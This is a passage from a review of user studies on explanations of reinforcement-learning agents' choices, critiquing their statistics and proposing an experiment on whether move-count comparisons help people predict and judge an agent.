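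The abstract also claims that non-experts' ratings varied less for percentages than for Q-values, but the printed standard deviations are 2.80 for percentages and 2.49 for Q-values. Ratings did vary less for percentages among the self-described experts. Their high marks for Q-values are a little suspicious, since even an expert learns almost nothing from "0.621" without a second value to compare it with.

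The preference for answers that compare two actions is much weaker evidence. Among people with little knowledge, adding the comparison raised ratings by 0.63 points for answers that used percentages and by 1.12 for those that used Q-values. But in all four scenarios, the single-action answer and the comparison explained different robot actions. In the simulated rooms, for example, the single-action answer explained the robot's first step, while the comparison explained its last, where the percentages were 100% and 0%. People may have preferred the comparison because the choice it explained was so obvious.

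The results for the robot arm even point the other way. Its comparison explained why it grabbed an object instead of moving left, while its single-action answer explained why it moved right. The average rating was 4.8 standard errors above the midpoint for the comparison and 9.5 for the single action. With Q-values, the comparison was also further below the midpoint than the single action. These statistics depend on the spread of the ratings as well as their average, so they don't prove that people liked the comparison less, but they suggest that the preference depends on the action. The researchers could have avoided this problem by randomly assigning the form of each answer, as they did for the units.

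The ratings also don't measure whether an answer is true. The real robot's comparison of 95.8% with 89.7% for two equivalent routes was misleading, but the raters had no way of knowing that. It got one of the most clearly positive results in the survey, 24.4 standard errors above the midpoint.

### Preferences for longer explanations and for reasons

Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people about the grid with traps and a monster. Participants saw explanations in pairs, picked the one that better helped them understand the agent, and then reported which properties had guided their choice. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information.

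The researchers warn that explanations of a single action may have seemed trivial, because the best next step was usually obvious in such a simple grid. They call the survey a pilot and report no significance tests. Some explanations were contrastive and others listed every consequence, but contrast wasn't among the properties people could name, so the survey doesn't show whether it helped. The preference for plenty of information might even be evidence against contrastive explanations, which are meant to leave things out.

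Chen and colleagues asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to rate explanations of a robot's route on three maps. Each map came with seven versions of the explanation, from none to a list of the critical moves with reasons. People rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the information and how much they trusted it to be correct.

Adding a reason to a single move, such as "because it leads to the shortest route", improved the ratings for understanding. Describing only the critical moves lowered those ratings compared with describing every move. Combining critical moves with reasons therefore didn't raise understanding as the researchers expected, but people spent less time on this version than on the full list. The researchers interpret the shorter time as a lower mental burden, but people may instead have skimmed. Only a test of what they had learned could distinguish the two possibilities.

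The "shortest route" reason also increased trust, while the "most flexible future route" reason had almost no effect. This is reassuring if the robot only minimises distance. But the trust question makes little sense for the version without an explanation, because that version contains no information that could be correct.

The statistics treat all 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21. This can make differences look more certain than they are. None of the seven versions stated what would have happened on another route, so the study tested the value of giving reasons more than that of comparing two routes.

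### Predicting the agent's next move

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their explanations on 81 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each person saw three maps on which an agent had to reach a green square, and predicted whether the agent would go up or down. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but people weren't told which.

The first prediction was rigged. Once the person had answered, the program chose the dangerous shapes so that the answer was wrong. The same shapes stayed dangerous on the other two maps, so people could learn from their mistake. After each prediction, everyone saw the correct answer, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

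| What people saw | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 18 of 21 |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 14 of 21 |
| Map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 |
| Correct answer only | 11 of 20 |

Guessing would get both predictions right a quarter of the time, so even people without an explanation had learned something. The difference between the first and last groups is only just statistically significant. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and one more wrong answer in the first group would push it above the usual limit of 0.05. The first group's advantage over the groups given the other two explanations wasn't significant. If the true success rates were 86% and 67%, a study would need 75 to 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two explanations.

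Judging by their written comments, 71% of the people given Experiential Explanations based their predictions on the kind of information the explanation provided, such as which objects were dangerous. The share was 28% for people given Q-values and 21% for those given the map of values. The other groups relied more on how the agent had behaved before.

This result supports naming the danger more than contrasting paths. An Experiential Explanation might include a warning that going down leads past the dangerous blue obstacles, and people needed to know about that danger for the next map. "Blue is dangerous" might have worked just as well. The Q-value explanation also compared both paths, with averages such as 9.85 and 9.69, but people who received it did only slightly better than those who got no explanation. Comparing paths seems to help little when people can't interpret the units.

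The researchers also used the survival game Crafter to see whether their explanations work in more complex environments. They report only how well the predictors matched the agent there, so the evidence that the explanations help people or don't comes from maps with one choice between up and down.

### Working out what the agent wants

A user who knows an agent's preferences can predict more than one of its moves. Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with different priorities for their simulated highway. People watched an agent in four situations and then answered questions about which of two rewards it prioritized, such as driving fast or changing lanes.

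In the first of two studies, 115 people on Mechanical Turk each saw one kind of explanation. One group watched plain videos of the agent. Another watched COViz videos, which also show what would have followed from the agent's second choice. A third group saw plain videos with bars for the reward components, and a fourth saw COViz videos together with bars. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 7:

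| Explanation | Correct answers | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain videos | 31% | 5.4 |
| COViz | 42% | 4.9 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 |

The combination did significantly better than COViz or reward bars alone, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The researchers consider both better than guessing. But a guess between two rewards is right half the time, so 42% and 45% would be worse than guessing unless the survey offered a third answer.

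In the second study, 49 people each saw all three kinds of explanation. The results were nearly the same as in the first study, at 40% for COViz, 48% for reward bars and 63% for the combination. People always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but practice can't explain the combination's advantage in the first study.

The improvement with the combined display could come from its second set of reward bars rather than from the video of the alternative. According to the paper's description of the displays, the reward bars on their own covered only the action the agent chose, while the combination had bars for both actions. The result therefore does not establish that people need both a picture of the alternative and the agent's reasons for rejecting it. To find out, the researchers would need a group that saw both sets of bars without the video.

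People didn't prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, although they had answered more questions correctly with it. One person called it "too confusing". In the first study, the plain videos got the highest satisfaction rating and the lowest score, so a designer who relied on ratings alone could have chosen the least helpful explanation. However, the differences in satisfaction and confidence weren't significant.

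Researchers have also run this kind of test on explanations that change the state. Olson and colleagues found that altered scenes from Space Invaders helped people tell a normal agent from one that couldn't see a certain object. Huber and colleagues point out that the task was fairly easy because people only had to notice an object that never changed.

Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents. One got the usual rewards, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for staying alive. People had to work out each agent's strategy and choose an agent suited to surviving or scoring points. The researchers report that their altered images best helped people understand the strategies. This shows that a counterfactual can teach people about an agent's aims, but not whether comparing two paths would teach them as much.

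### Judging whether the agent's choice suits the user

A user may understand why a robot took the longer route and still want it to take the shorter one. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore tested whether people could tell if a robot's plan matched a given set of preferences. Each person received a list of prices, such as $1 for every second of travel, and decided whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. It was the best in half of the scenarios, and in the others the robot had planned with different priorities.

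The researchers analysed the answers of 99 people, who each judged three routes. Everyone saw each route on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw one to three alternative routes, with the gains and losses the robot would have had on each.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which isn't the same thing. For an average person and an average question, the printed coefficients give these chances of a correct answer:

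| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the user's | 44% | 75% |

People who got the explanations were 1.3 to 1.7 times as likely to be correct. This is a large improvement, and it is larger when the robot's plan doesn't suit them, which is when they need the help more.

Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But people made more mistakes when the robot had the wrong priorities, and they were about as confident as when it had the right ones. The researchers therefore combined correctness and confidence in one score. A correct answer scores from 0 to +4 and a wrong one from 0 to −4, with greater confidence moving the score further from 0. Explanations improved this score by 1.72 points.

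The people with explanations had more information, because they saw alternative routes that the others would have had to find themselves. They could then work out each route's price with a calculator. A plain table of the same routes might have helped as much as the sentences. To take part, people also had to pass a test on applying the prices and have completed over 50,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk, so they were probably better at such work than most users.

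For the grid, this suggests that "Your path takes 10 moves, mine takes 7" could help a user who cares only about speed to approve the agent's choice. A user who also cares about traps would need to hear about those too.

### When a complete description works better

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) report the least favourable result for contrastive explanations. They compared two ways of describing an agent's entire policy. A complete explanation gave an action for every situation. A contrastive explanation gave an action only where the agent acted differently from a character called Alice, and stated that the agent otherwise did the same as Alice.

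People first memorised Alice's rule: go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if the way is blocked. They then had to predict the agent's move from a marked square in the maze and a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. Small trees had 4 or 5 possible endings, and large ones had 9 or 10. Each person answered eight questions, four with each kind of explanation.

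The researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, so most answers were correct and response time was the main measure:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster explanation | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |

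When both trees were small, people tended to be faster with the complete one, but the p-value was 0.052. They also found small complete trees significantly easier than contrastive trees of either size. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Contrastive trees were not significantly better than complete ones on any measure, even when they were about half as long.

Forgetting Alice's rule can't be the main reason for the delay, because 98% of people recalled it correctly when tested halfway through the contrastive questions. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the rule in mind while reading the tree took extra effort. In half of the contrastive questions, the tree led to "same as Alice", so people had to apply a second rule to get the answer. In the other half, the tree gave the action directly. Comparing response times for these two kinds of question would show whether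 the extra step caused the delay.

The study's results may not apply to people who find such diagrams hard, because the researchers excluded the 36 of 87 recruits who failed the practice questions. All the trees were also small enough to fit on a screen. A complete description of a much larger policy might be unreadable, and a short list of differences could then be more useful.

The reply about 10 and 7 moves explains one choice instead of a whole policy, and the user already knows the alternative because they suggested it. But the result still suggests that the reply should give both lengths, as in "Yours takes 10 moves, mine takes 7." "Mine is three moves shorter than yours" would require the user to know or work out the length of their own path, much as "same as Alice" requires them to remember Alice's rule.

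Contrast may also suit tasks that require a comparison, such as choosing between two agents, better than tasks that don't, such as predicting one agent's move. Narayanan and colleagues mention earlier work by Amitai and Amir, in which people were better at choosing the stronger of two agents after seeing where the agents differed than after seeing a complete summary of each.

### A study for the "10 moves against 7" sentence

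None of these studies tests whether a comparison of move counts helps people. A suitable experiment could use a set of floors like the seven-move grid. On each floor, participants would draw the path they would take and then watch the agent take its own. If the two paths differed, they would get one of four replies, with each person randomly assigned to the same kind of reply throughout:

| Reply | Purpose |
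|---|---|
| No reply | Shows what people learn from watching the agent |
| "I compared your path with mine and chose mine." | Shows the effect of getting any reply at all |
| "My path takes 7 moves." | Gives a move count without a comparison |
| "Your path takes 10 moves, mine takes 7." | The explanation to be tested |

All groups would see the same floors and actions. This avoids a problem in the survey by Cruz and colleagues, where the form of the answer was confounded with the robot's action. The most important comparison is between the last two replies. If they worked equally well, the benefit would come from the number of moves rather than the contrast.

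People who can study the floor plan at leisure don't need the explanation, because they can count the squares themselves. The experimenters could therefore show each plan for ten seconds, which is long enough to see both routes but probably not to count their squares. Participants could pay a small part of their bonus to look again, which would also show how often people check a reply before relying on it.

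After seeing replies on several floors, participants would predict the agent's first step on new floors without any help. The new floors should separate people who understand the agent from those who have learned a simpler rule. For example, if the northern route takes only 6 moves, the agent goes north. Someone who has learned only that the agent goes east or avoids gates would get this wrong.

Other floors could test whether people read too much into a true sentence. Suppose the northern route has a visible trap on its fourth square, and the reply still correctly gives 10 moves for north and 7 for east. If the experimenters then shorten the northern route to 6 moves but leave the trap, the agent still goes east. People who thought the three extra moves were the only reason for going east would predict north. If the comparison group made this mistake more often than the group without a reply,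 the sentence would have misled them even though it was true.

If each person made one prediction, the study would need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 55% to 70%. Four groups would require about 640 people, several times as many as in most of the studies above. Asking each person for several predictions would reduce this number, but the analysis would have to allow for some people being better at the task than others, as Sukkerd and colleagues' analysis did.

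**Planting false explanations.** On a quarter of the floors with replies, the agent's choice would be bad because the new door from the earlier example shortens the user's path to 5 moves. The agent, which has no information about the door, would still go east, and the comparison group would still read "Your path takes 10 moves, mine takes 7." The other groups would see the same floor and bad choice, but no false statement.

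Participants would then decide which of the two paths a second robot should take, rate their confidence, and earn a bonus for every move their choice saved. The agent's path is three moves shorter than the other on an ordinary floor, but two moves longer on a floor with the new door. The experimenters should warn participants at the start that the agent can make mistakes, and tell them afterwards which replies were false.

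**Measuring misplaced trust.** The simplest measure is how much more often people follow the agent's bad choices after reading the false comparison than after getting no reply. But this can't be judged without the good choices. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Follow the agent when it is right | Follow the agent when it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
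| No reply | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Comparison | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

The comparison makes people follow the agent more often in both cases, but it makes them slightly worse at telling a good choice from a bad one. People would still save about 0.4 moves per floor on average by reading the comparisons, because three quarters of them were true. If more than about 56% were false, people would lose moves instead.

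Scoring the confidence ratings from −4 to +4, as Sukkerd and colleagues did, would show whether people became more certain of wrong decisions. Participants could also rate their satisfaction with the replies, but only after the other tasks, so that the rating doesn't influence their decisions. If people rated the false comparisons as highly as the true ones, the satisfaction ratings would not show which replies people should believe.
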